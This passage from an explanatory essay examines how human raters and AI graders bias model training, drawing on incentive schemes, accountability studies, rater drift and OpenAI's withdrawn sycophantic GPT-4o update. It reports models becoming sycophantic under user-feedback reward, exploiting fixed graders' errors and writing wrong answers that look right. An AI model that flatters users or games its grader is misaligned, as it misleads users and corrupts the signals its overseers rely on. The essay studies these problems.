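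In the example of the balanced and cold outputs, the second rater alone would choose the balanced output. An honest first rater doesn't change that choice, so they pay nothing and get 0.5. If the first rater misreports, the second rater loses 0.5, and the first rater has to pay that amount. The cold output is worth 0.75 to the first rater, so they are left with only 0.25.

Unlike a median, this approach accounts for the strength of preferences and can still maximise total satisfaction. But participants must be able to put a monetary value on their preferences and be willing to pay. That is more reasonable to ask of customers than of hired raters, who expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan expect billing to be complicated.

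Hao and Duan instead adjust each rater's influence over time. Their raters state the probability that people will prefer the first of two answers. After releasing the model, the developer learns which answer customers preferred and multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α × average squared error

where α determines how heavily errors count. A rater who believes the probability is 60% can expect a squared error of 0.24 by reporting 0.6 and 0.40 by reporting 1.0. With α at 0.4, close to what Hao and Duan recommend for five raters over ten rounds, the honest rater would have on average about twice the exaggerator's weight after ten rounds.

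Hao and Duan also claim that a median does not encourage honesty, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what raters want. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want the model to behave in a certain way, while Hao and Duan assume that raters want their own reports to carry weight. Under a median, only the report the developer picks has any weight, so raters all report the same number, whatever they believe.

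A rater who wants to change the model might get around Hao and Duan's scheme by reporting honestly for months, then using their accumulated weight on the one topic they care about. The scheme also treats customers' preferences as the truth, so a rater who correctly predicts that customers will enjoy flattery gains influence. Hao and Duan tested it only in simulations, with randomly generated opinions and customer verdicts.

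### Do paid raters try to steer the model?

A rater gains from exaggerating only under certain conditions. They have to know roughly how the developer combines judgements and which way the other raters lean. They also need a stable aim, which they may not have, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often contradicted their own earlier scores. Finally, they need enough influence to change the result. If one of 100 raters reports 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average rises by only 0.004, but if twenty do so, it rises by 0.08. The risk is therefore greater if raters coordinate, or if a handful of them judge all the answers on a specialist subject.

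*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be strategic or ideologically motivated. But there seems to be no published study showing that paid raters have misreported their choices to steer a language model.

The closest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people on Prolific responded to proposed splits of $10. About half were told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. These people rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others, but the two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 to $6. In a second experiment, people training an AI rejected unfair offers more often even when only others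 would face it.

Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them less than a cent on average. A rater who could lose a contract has much more at stake.

Treiman, Ho and Kool reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) that the change in behaviour also continued after the training ended. People who had trained the AI still rejected more unfair offers when they played again, although the researchers had told them that these choices wouldn't be used for training. This looks more like habit than strategy. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from his university, WashU, Kool said that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", but the researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

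These participants may have sincerely wanted a fair AI, so they weren't necessarily misreporting anything. Still, people who know they are training an AI may choose differently from people who don't, even when the outcome won't affect them.

### Users judging answers to their own questions

There is more direct evidence that users try to steer algorithms. In a survey after a laboratory experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that about 47% of participants clearly described changing their behaviour to influence recommendations on platforms they used, while 28% said they didn't and the rest gave ambiguous answers. But someone's clicks can noticeably change their own recommendations, whereas one click has almost no effect on a model shared by hundreds of millions of people.

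Users can have more influence when they act together. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues write that users deliberately trained it to be racist and sexist, and that its account had to be shut down within 16 hours.

Most users probably have no such plan. They give a thumbs-up because an answer pleased them, and they have a personal interest in what it says because it concerns their own question. Nobody pays them to be careful or checks their verdicts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that developers can't use contracts, performance tests or golden questions with anonymous users. It proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and trusting users more if they prefer the better model's answers. This could identify people who click at random. But a user who always picks the more flattering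 answer would look reliable if the better model also flattered more.

Strategyproof methods don't solve this problem either, because users who enjoy flattery are reporting their preferences honestly. If most users prefer the flattering answer, so does the median user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the sycophantic update the company withdrew. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

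OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' clicks, changed the model's memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI said the clicks were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the sycophancy. Memory had also made it worse in some cases. In OpenAI's early assessment, user feedback was one of several changes that together weakened the main reward signal.

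OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each signal, but made-up numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3, and user feedback raises it by 0.5. The answer's combined score falls by 0.22 if the main signal has 90% of the weight, but rises by 0.10 if the two signals have equal weight. If the model starts out equally likely to choose either answer and the drift penalty λ is 0.1, this change in weights would take the best attainable model from choosing the flattering answer 10% of the time to choosing it 73% of the time.

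OpenAI's pre-release checks were vulnerable to the same bias. It tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. These users liked the update, as one would expect from its training. OpenAI's other behaviour tests also looked good, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The expert testers who had doubts hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

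OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users seemed happy. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Measuring long-term satisfaction would still depend on users' opinions, but by then they might know whether the model's advice had been good.

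## Does being checked make an evaluator fairer?

A developer may review a hired rater's choices, compare them with an expert's, or ask the rater for reasons. Accountability, meaning the expectation of such a check, sometimes makes evaluators more careful and less partial. The effect depends on what the checker can see and whether the evaluator knows what the checker wants.

### What the evaluator knows about the checker

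*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens a bias, leaves it unchanged or strengthens it. It concludes that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and is more interested in how people reach a judgement than in what they conclude.

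An evaluator who knows what the audience thinks can satisfy it by agreeing, without looking hard at the evidence. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a thesis on staff appraisal, recounts Tetlock's earlier finding that people shifted their decisions towards the audience's view when they knew it, and could become more inclined to rationalise decisions they had already made. People who didn't know the audience's view reasoned in a more vigilant and complex way.

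Timing matters for a similar reason. If a developer asks a rater to defend each choice only after the batch is finished, the rater may give good arguments for bad choices.

Careful thought can make some biases worse. Lerner and Tetlock discuss experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use all the information they had. A rater who expects a review might likewise give credit for every heading and citation in an answer, including those that add nothing.

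Checks also differ in whether they cover the outcome or the process. Under outcome accountability, a rater loses pay if the choice differs from a reference answer. Under process accountability, the rater has to show that they opened the sources and read both answers. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability, and also points out blind spots in that research. Process checks have obvious weaknesses when applied to raters, who can tick every box on a checklist without reading. Requiring written reasons also favours answers whose merits are easy to put into words, because "It cites three sources" is easier to write and defend than "I understood it better".

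Much of this evidence comes from students in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) instead studied professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A rater who works through a contractor answers to at least the contractor and the developer, and may know a good deal about what each likes.

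### Answering to the person being rated

Research on staff appraisal shows that the effect of being checked depends heavily on who the audience is. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students work through a manager's paperwork and watch a videotaped simulation, in two sessions over two weeks, and then rate performance. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter rated more accurately. The experimenter had no reason to want high or low ratings, so the students could not please the experimenter by skewing them.

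Having to face the person being rated can bias an evaluator. Hall (2015), reviewing the research on accountability, lists flawed performance evaluations among its harmful effects and cites an experiment by Klimoski and Inks, in which people who expected to meet a subordinate for a feedback session moved their ratings towards the subordinate's self-assessment. Doyle, in *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, calls this kind of pressure appeasement-accountability and distinguishes it from accuracy-accountability.

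Consequences for the person being rated also push ratings up. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775. Each compared ratings given for administrative purposes, such as pay rises and promotions, with ratings given for research or staff development. The administrative ratings were higher by 0.32 standard deviations on average. An average administrative rating would therefore be higher than about 63% of the ratings given for research or development.

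The average conceals a lot of variation. Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight to keep those three from dominating. They estimated that the true effect in different settings could range from −0.46 to 1.11, which means that in some places administrative ratings are probably the lower ones. The differences between types of study help to explain why:

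| Comparison | Larger gap (standard deviations) | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 0.41 in the field | 0.09 in laboratories |
| Rater | 0.50 for people in organisations | 0.22 for students |
| Direction | 0.40 when rating subordinates | 0.09 when rating superiors |

Managers who rated real subordinates with real consequences were therefore the most lenient. Several of these groups contained only six to eleven studies. The higher ratings were also not necessarily less accurate, since nobody knew the employees' true performance. But the pattern suggests laboratory experiments on accountability underestimate the pressure managers feel.

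Raters of model outputs escape most of this pressure, because no one loses a pay rise over their ratings or comes to their office to complain. Leniency does little harm when raters choose between two answers, since it favours both equally, but it does more harm when they score answers one at a time. Suppose one answer deserves a 4 out of 5 and another a 5, and a lenient rater adds a point wherever the scale allows. Both get a 5, so the reward model can't learn from the scores which was better. AI graders usually score answers one at a time too, so any leniency they show when a prompt mentions consequences would matter for the same reason.

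### Checking verdicts against a camera

When a baseball batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch was a strike, which helps the pitcher, or a ball, which helps the batter. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) asked whether umpires favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnic group. According to SMU, Sulaeman's university, they analysed 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008, of which umpires had called 1.89 million.

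About a third of major-league parks then had QuesTec, a four-camera system that recorded where each pitch went. Umpires knew that the league used QuesTec to assess them and considered their work substandard if more than 10% of their calls differed from the system's. The researchers adjusted for the individual umpire, pitcher and batter, so they could compare how the same umpires behaved with and without the cameras.

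In parks without cameras, a minority pitcher's chance of a called strike was 0.63 percentage points higher when the umpire was from the same group. For white pitchers the difference was 0.25 points. In parks with cameras, the chance was lower when the umpire was from the same group, by 1.03 points for minority pitchers and 0.33 points for white pitchers. The direct effect of favouritism was small. If a pitcher throws 100 pitches in a game and the umpire calls 54 of them, 0.63 points amounts to about one extra strike every three games.

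Umpires also showed favouritism where it was hardest to notice: on pitches at the edge of the strike zone, where they had most discretion, on pitches that would not end the batter's turn, and at poorly attended games. Calling important pitches in front of big crowds seemed to affect them much as the cameras did. This suggests that umpires held the bias back when someone might catch it, and the reversed signs suggest that some may have overcorrected.

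The league's 10% rule can't explain the change by itself. An umpire could keep a bias of 0.63 percentage points and stay well within the limit. The league also couldn't easily prove that one umpire had such a bias. If about a third of called pitches are strikes, it would need roughly 45,000 calls for pitchers from the umpire's own group, and as many for other pitchers, before the difference was twice its standard error. Umpires more likely responded to a general sense that someone was watching.

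Other researchers have questioned whether the bias existed. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, closely examined a 2007 version of the study and was left unsure. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes two later papers that re-examined the claim with data from 1997–2008 and 1989–2010. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how the results can change with the dataset, the period, the statistical method and the racial classification of players. The study therefore offers some evidence that monitoring suppresses favouritism, but the favouritism it found was slight and may depend on the method of analysis.

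Pitchers seem to have adapted too. According to SMU's account, minority pitchers threw more often through the middle of the strike zone when there were no cameras to protect them. Those pitches left less to the umpire's judgment but were easier to hit, so the pitchers' records understated their ability. Similarly, if evaluators punish blunt answers only on disputed questions during training, a model may become vague on those questions and stay direct elsewhere.

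### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Cameras did not change who employed the umpires. In other settings, the bias comes from whoever appoints the evaluator. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares two sports in which judges tend to favour athletes from their own country. In ski jumping, a central body picks the Olympic judges and is less likely to choose those who have shown more national bias. In figure skating, national federations pick the judges and are more likely to choose the more biased ones.

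Ski-jumping judges adjust their marks to offset a colleague's favouritism, whereas skating judges appear to trade votes, so the same number of judges can correct a bias in one sport and spread it in the other.

Pollution auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India, had an even plainer conflict of interest, because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants continued as before. For the other half, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent staff to do back-checks, which repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that matched the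 back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because a false report no longer protected them.

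This is the strongest of the field studies, because plants were chosen at random for the new rules and the back-checks supplied a physical measurement. But it can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks all began together. The accuracy bonus came later, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn how strictly the researchers would check.

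A rater rarely has such a direct conflict of interest, since the developer paying for the ratings usually wants them to be accurate. When a developer hires raters to compare its model with a competitor's for an advertisement, the conflict is closer to the one in Gujarat. A labelling company that reports on the quality of its own raters also has a reason to make the figures look good.

### Publicity and secrecy

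After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, figure skating's governing body tried to reduce corruption by hiding which judge had given which mark. A judge who had sold a vote could then no longer prove to the buyer that they had delivered it. But the change also kept journalists and fans from spotting a judge who always favoured the same country.

In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz compared the marks skaters received from panels with and without a judge from their own country, a method that works even when nobody knows who gave each mark. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly after the reform that made marks anonymous. Skating also changed its judging in other ways during the same period, so anonymity may not have caused the rise, but it evidently didn't eliminate the favoritism.

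Evidence from basketball points in the opposite direction. Price and Wolfers's *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* found that players received up to 4% fewer fouls when their race matched that of the refereeing crew. Newspapers reported this widely in May 2007. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2013) compared the years before and after the publicity, and found that the bias had persisted in the seasons after the original data ended but disappeared after the news coverage. The league told the researchers that it hadn't changed referees' training or incentives in response.

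Pope, Price and Wolfers think referees changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias. Referees may also have expected journalists to start counting the fouls they called, which would be an effect of accountability rather than awareness. The study had no comparison group of referees who missed the news, so it can't rule out some other change in 2007.

The four studies combine these influences differently:

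| Evaluators | Checking | Publicity | Choice and pay of evaluators | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball umpires | Cameras in some parks | No change | No change | Small advantage disappeared and reversed |
| Skating judges | Harder for outsiders | Names removed from marks | Federations still chose judges | Rose slightly |
| Basketball referees | No new checks by the league | Heavy press coverage | No change | Disappeared |
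| Pollution auditors | Random back-checks | No change | Random assignment and central payment, later with accuracy pay | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% |

Accuracy pay has the least evidence of its own, because only the auditors received it, and only on top of everything else.

### What a developer can check without a right answer

An umpire's call and an auditor's reading can both be checked against a physical fact. Some judgements of model outputs can also be checked against facts, such as whether a quotation is genuine, and a developer could back-check a random sample of these, much as the researchers did with auditors' readings in Gujarat. But when a rater judges which of two condolence messages is kinder, a checker can only compare that judgement with another opinion.

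A developer can still detect some favouritism in such cases. Studies of referees and skating judges tested whether verdicts changed with something that should have made no difference, such as a player's race or a judge's nationality, without establishing the right verdict on each foul or routine. A developer can do the same by showing some raters an answer under its own brand and others the identical answer under a competitor's. If the answer wins 55% of the time under one name and 50% under the other, the name has affected the verdict, whichever answer is better.

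This works only for features that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as a brand name. Length doesn't qualify, because a longer answer is sometimes more helpful, and the developer would first have to decide how much length should count. The same problem applies to warmth, which some users reasonably want.

The developer could then tell raters what it had found, as the newspapers did for the referees. This is easy, but it also tells raters what the developer thinks. If the developer announces that raters favour long answers, some may start choosing short ones to win its approval, and the bias could reverse, as it apparently did among the umpires.

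### Learning to please the checker

A check based on someone's opinion can replace one bias with another. Suppose a developer's expert reviews a sample of each rater's work, and raters whose choices match the expert's keep their contracts. Between two equally good answers, the expert prefers the longer one 62% of the time. On such comparisons:

| Rater's approach | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|
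| No preference about length | 50% |
| Shares the expert's taste, choosing the longer answer 62% of the time | 53% |
| Always chooses the longer answer | 62% |

The rater who does best always predicts the expert's favourite, as a "yes man" would. Sincerely sharing the expert's taste earns much less.

The reward model then learns an exaggerated version of the expert's taste. If half the raters always choose the longer answer and the other half have no preference about length, the longer answer wins 75% of these comparisons. That is a preference of 1.10 in log-odds, compared with the expert's 0.5.

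Suppose, too, that these raters used to favour flattery, and that many flattering answers are short. Once they start picking the longer answer, their flattery bias shrinks and a length bias replaces it. The developer sees the raters agree with its expert more often and may conclude that they have become fairer, and golden questions might not reveal the change in bias.

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest keeping the expert's view unknown, but a developer can't hide its wishes completely, because it has to write instructions and most instructions describe what a good answer looks like. It can still give raters criteria without showing them which answers its expert chose, and it can have several experts with different tastes do the checking. Feedback undoes some of this, because raters learn a little more about the expert from every correction. If an expert chose one kind of answer 62%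 of the time when the answers were equally good, a rater who kept count would need to see about 70 of those choices before the difference from an even split was twice its standard error.

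## Does it matter how long an evaluator stays?

Raters who stay on a project can get better at the work, but they also have more time to learn what the client's experts like. Staying long can mean having years of experience, knowing the people under review for a long time, holding a secure post, or just working for six hours without a break, and these don't have to go together. Most of the evidence comes from exam markers, patent examiners and people who label tweets or photographs, not from raters of model outputs.

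### Experience

Experience makes little difference to exam marking. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate on an English essay, although individual markers' accuracy varied over time. Royal-Dawson and Baird compared how 57 markers, including graduates, trainee teachers, teachers and experienced markers, marked the same 98 students' work. Most questions didn't require teaching experience, but people who had never taught were slightly less reliable on the Shakespeare tasks. Experience may therefore help when marking depends on knowledge that a short training session can't supply.

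Markers can become harsher or more lenient over time. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how harshly essay markers scored in five successive periods and found that their severity moved towards the average. The markers may have been learning the standard or learning to score like everyone else.

The effect on results seems to be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* puts the cumulative effect of drift at less than one point on scales several hundred points wide, although the company scores exams and so has an interest in that finding. *Marking consistency over time*, from the British exam board AQA, also found examiners' leniency fairly stable. Senior examiners suspected that accuracy fell as deadlines approached, but the evidence was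 anecdotal.

These findings are only partly reassuring for model training. Growing harshness, like leniency, does little harm when a rater is choosing between two answers. But a rater who slowly comes to value warmth over accuracy starts to prefer different answers, and a measure of severity could miss this.

Patent examiners provide better evidence on long careers. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 US examiners. Supervisors assign applications largely at random within each technical field, so senior examiners aren't just given the easier ones. An examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application must grant the patent.

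Lemley and Sampat had earlier found that patent examiners with more years of service granted more patents. But they mostly compared different examiners at one point in time, and those who stay at the patent office may have been more generous from the start. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners over time and separated the effect of years of service from that of promotions. An examiner's grant rate rose by nearly 8 percentage points after the first two years, stayed there for a few years, and then declined, returning to its starting level after 14 years.

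A developer could make a similar mistake when comparing veteran raters with newcomers. If it drops raters who often disagree with its expert, the veterans will agree with the expert more than the newcomers do, even if nobody's judgement has changed.

Promotion affected grant rates more than long service did. In one of the simplest fields, examiners at grade GS-7 had 19.7 hours per application and those at GS-14 had 10.2. The same examiner's grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.8 points higher after adjustment for years of service. After promotion, examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected an idea as obvious, a rejection that takes a lot of work to justify. Other inventors generally cited the resulting patents less. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that examiners were short of time. A developer that expects experienced raters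 to work faster may therefore lose some of the benefit of their experience.

### Knowing the person under review

The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study of a firm that used forced distribution, which limits how many workers can get each grade. Supervisors gave higher ratings to subordinates they had worked with for longer, and lower ratings to those whose age differed more from their own. The ratings still predicted who would be promoted and perform well later. Favouritism could explain the higher ratings in longer relationships, but so could weaker workers leaving early. Under forced distribution, favouring a long-standing subordinate is likely to deprive someone else of a good grade.

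Even when answers are unsigned, a rater who compares successive versions of one company's model for a year may come to recognise its style and start to treat it as normal. Users may be more exposed to this effect, since someone who talks to the same chatbot every day could dislike a new version partly because it is unfamiliar.

### Hours without a break

Verdicts can change within a single session. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that people labelling hate speech became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017) found in three datasets that the previous item also affected the verdict. For example, a poor item could push the next score up or down.

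If every rater sees the comparisons in the same order, these effects affect the same items and become a shared bias. Giving each rater a different random order turns most of that bias into noise. Random ordering doesn't remove an overall trend, such as Beck's, which lowers the average across all items.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined data from 2,571 people who each labelled 200 photographs, with 10 attention checks mixed in. Overall accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved early on, declined in the second half and partly recovered, yet passed eight of the ten checks, so a total score on attention checks can hide a bad stretch. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so the cases don't show how common such changes are. If a rater guesses on the last 80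 of 200 comparisons, 40% of their labels are random, the same share as in the earlier coin-flipping example.

Longer projects bring other problems. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With five labels, this means that two students gave the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. Two of the students also began to give the same label many times in a row, as if on autopilot.

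Speed didn't explain the decline, since the students sped up mostly before agreement fell. The time between their verdicts was a better predictor. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when they did so more than a day apart. But the long gaps came mainly in the later batches, around tests and the end of the semester, so the study can't separate their effect from that of fatigue or other work. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute might also have been sitting together.

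Some apparent drift may be ordinary inconsistency. Abercrombie and colleagues had people redo items they had already completed in four language tasks, and their answers differed on more than 25% of items. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1964 study by Converse in which people were asked the same political questions again months later, and their answers to some were close to random.

A developer can check for drift by having a rater repeat old comparisons and seeing whether the changed verdicts mostly go one way. If a rater changes 100 verdicts between a long and a short answer, and 50 of the changes favour the long one, the rater is inconsistent but hasn't drifted. If 65 do, the difference from an even split is three times its standard error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks against drift, but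 does not measure how well they work.

### A hypothesis about distressing work

Distressing work may also change raters' preferences over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose untested hypothesis about emotional validation appeared earlier, expect strained raters to favour answers that comfort the user immediately and are slow to suggest practical help. Strain might come from the comparisons themselves, if users' prompts concern abuse or suicide, or from safety work the same people do for the same contractor. Most of the public evidence of strain concerns content moderators and safety labellers.

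The hypothesis predicts that a rater's preference for validating answers rises with total exposure to distressing material. Testing this properly requires companies' private records, because public datasets often give the time of a verdict but don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually omit breaks and earlier tasks. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

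Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have so far published only a plan for an audit. Its pilot would give 200 prompts to versions of Tülu 3, a publicly available model, from three successive training stages. It would collect five answers to each prompt from each version, or 3,000 in all, to test whether software can reliably measure comfort, validation and delayed advice in them. Even a clear result would not show that strained raters had caused any pattern in the answers.

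### Long contracts and secure contracts

A short contract limits how much a rater can learn about the client's tastes. In the earlier example, a rater needed to see about 70 of an expert's choices between equally good answers to detect a preference for length. Suppose the rater judges 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert rechecks 5% of them, and 10% of those are between equally good answers. The rater then sees five such choices a week and needs 14 weeks to see 70.

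Short contracts also waste training. Twenty hours of paid instruction for a new rater would take up a quarter of a two-week contract at 40 hours a week, but less than 4% of a three-month one. A developer that keeps replacing raters may struggle to find anyone who can judge specialist answers well.

Security affects whether raters have a reason to use what they have learned. A rater who hopes for renewal may avoid telling a client that its new model is worse than the old one. A rater with guaranteed pay for a fixed term has less to fear, whether the term is long or short. These considerations suggest the following combinations:

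| | Renewal depends on pleasing the client | Pay guaranteed for a fixed term |
|---|---|---|
| Short stay | Reason to please, but little time to learn how | Little reason to please; skill soon lost |
| Long stay | Reason to please, and knowledge of the client's tastes | Knowledge of those tastes, but less reason to follow them; skill kept |

By this reasoning, the greatest risk comes from a long series of short, renewable contracts. But guaranteed pay can reduce effort, as it did in Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment. A long secure contract also gives a careless rater, or one with unusual tastes, more time to influence the data.

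The patent office offers a partial test of independence, although it concerns freedom from review and not protection from dismissal. Examiners need a senior colleague's approval until two late promotions let them sign first some, and then all, of their decisions alone. Frakes and Wasserman's figures allow a comparison with the promotion just before:

| Promotion | Cut in review time | Approval by a senior colleague | Rise in grant rate | Rise, adjusted for years of service |
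|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-12 to GS-13 | 13% | Still required | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
| GS-13 to partial authority | 8% | Not required for first decisions | 2.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Partial authority to GS-14 | 7% | Not required | 2.9 points | 3.1 points |

If only time mattered, the largest cut in time should generally have the largest effect. The unadjusted figures show this pattern, but the adjusted figures show the reverse, which would be consistent with losing the reviewer having an additional effect. The differences are too small to be conclusive, and each further hour lost may also matter more when fewer remain. Frakes and Wasserman attribute the rises in grant rates mainly to time, because grant rates also rose after promotions that left review unchanged.

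### When an AI grader stays the same

Fatigue and the prospect of contract renewal don't affect an AI grader. Its tenure is the time a model spends training against one version of it. That version stays fixed, but training changes the model's answers and favours any that the grader overrates.

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's classic experiment, described earlier, scores from fixed reward models kept rising after real quality had begun to fall. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite Rafailov and colleagues, who found related failures in methods like DPO that use no separate reward model.

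A simple example shows how harder optimisation exposes rare errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains some feature that makes the grader give it an unbeatable score. If the developer generates several candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping a worthless answer grows with the number of candidates. Adding another grader with an equal error rate and using the lower of the two scores helps, because a worthless answer then has to fool both:

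| Candidates | One grader | Two graders that share half their errors | Two graders with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.1% |

A grader's small lean can also have a growing effect if the grader stays for several rounds of training and each round penalises drift from the model the previous round produced. Suppose the grader favours a chatty style by 0.05 in log-odds, and the drift penalty λ is 0.1. Under the formula given earlier, each round multiplies the odds of a chatty answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A model that starts at 50% can reach 62% after one round, 73% after two and 88% after four. If the penalty always refers to the original model, the optimum stays at 62% after any number of rounds.

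### Refreshing, rotating and retraining graders

A developer can refresh a grader by training it on new human comparisons of the model's current answers. This corrects errors that raters can see. But if the model has learned to write wrong answers that look right, raters may approve of them, and the refreshed grader will then reward them with more confidence. The model can also exploit the grader's remaining errors until the next refresh.

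Replacing a grader removes its peculiarities but also changes the standard. Suppose the model's average score rises from 7.0 to 7.4 when a new grader takes over. If the new grader gives the old answers an average of 7.3, only 0.1 of the rise reflects better answers. The developer therefore has to keep some old answers and score them with both graders.

Rotation assigns each answer to one of several graders at random. If five graders have independent leans of about 0.5, their average lean is typically about 0.22. With λ at 0.1, that still moves a model from 50% to about 90%, compared with 99% for a single grader. Five graders are too few to cancel much, and rotation doesn't reduce any lean they share, a particular concern when they come from the same model family.

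Joint training updates the grader alongside the model, so the grader can learn to reject a new trick soon after it appears. To do this, the grader needs corrections from outside the pair. If it learns mainly from its own verdicts or the model's, both can drift towards answers that neither raters nor users would choose, while the scores keep improving. The developer could check for this drift by comparing the scores with a fixed set of human judgements kept out of training.

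A new grader may also inherit the old one's bias. Tülu 3's training shows how this could happen. GPT-4o wrote some of the answers from which the model first learned, and later supplied preference ratings for further training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a pattern in GPT-4o's judgements could pass to a model that never encountered GPT-4o's human raters. A developer who trains a replacement grader on its predecessor's verdicts can pass on a bias in the same way.

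## Do AI graders play favourites?

An AI grader can favour an answer for at least four reasons besides its quality. The answer's author may be the grader itself, a model from the same family, or a model that learned from the grader's text. The prompt may also attribute the answer to the grader, truly or falsely. Researchers have tested all four, with very different results. Graders can also be too lenient with every answer, and one experiment suggests that they become more lenient when the prompt mentions the consequences of a bad score.

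### When the grader's own answer really is better

A grader that prefers its own answers to other models' answers 65% of the time may be unbiased, because strong models write good answers and impartial experts might also choose them 65% of the time. A weak model that chooses its own answers only 50% of the time would still be biased if experts would choose them 40% of the time.

Tasks with a checkable result can separate favouritism from good judgement. On a maths problem, a grader that chooses its own correct answer over a wrong one has judged well. Its choice is evidence of favouritism only if it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, who found that stronger models preferred their own outputs more, but largely because those outputs were objectively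 better.

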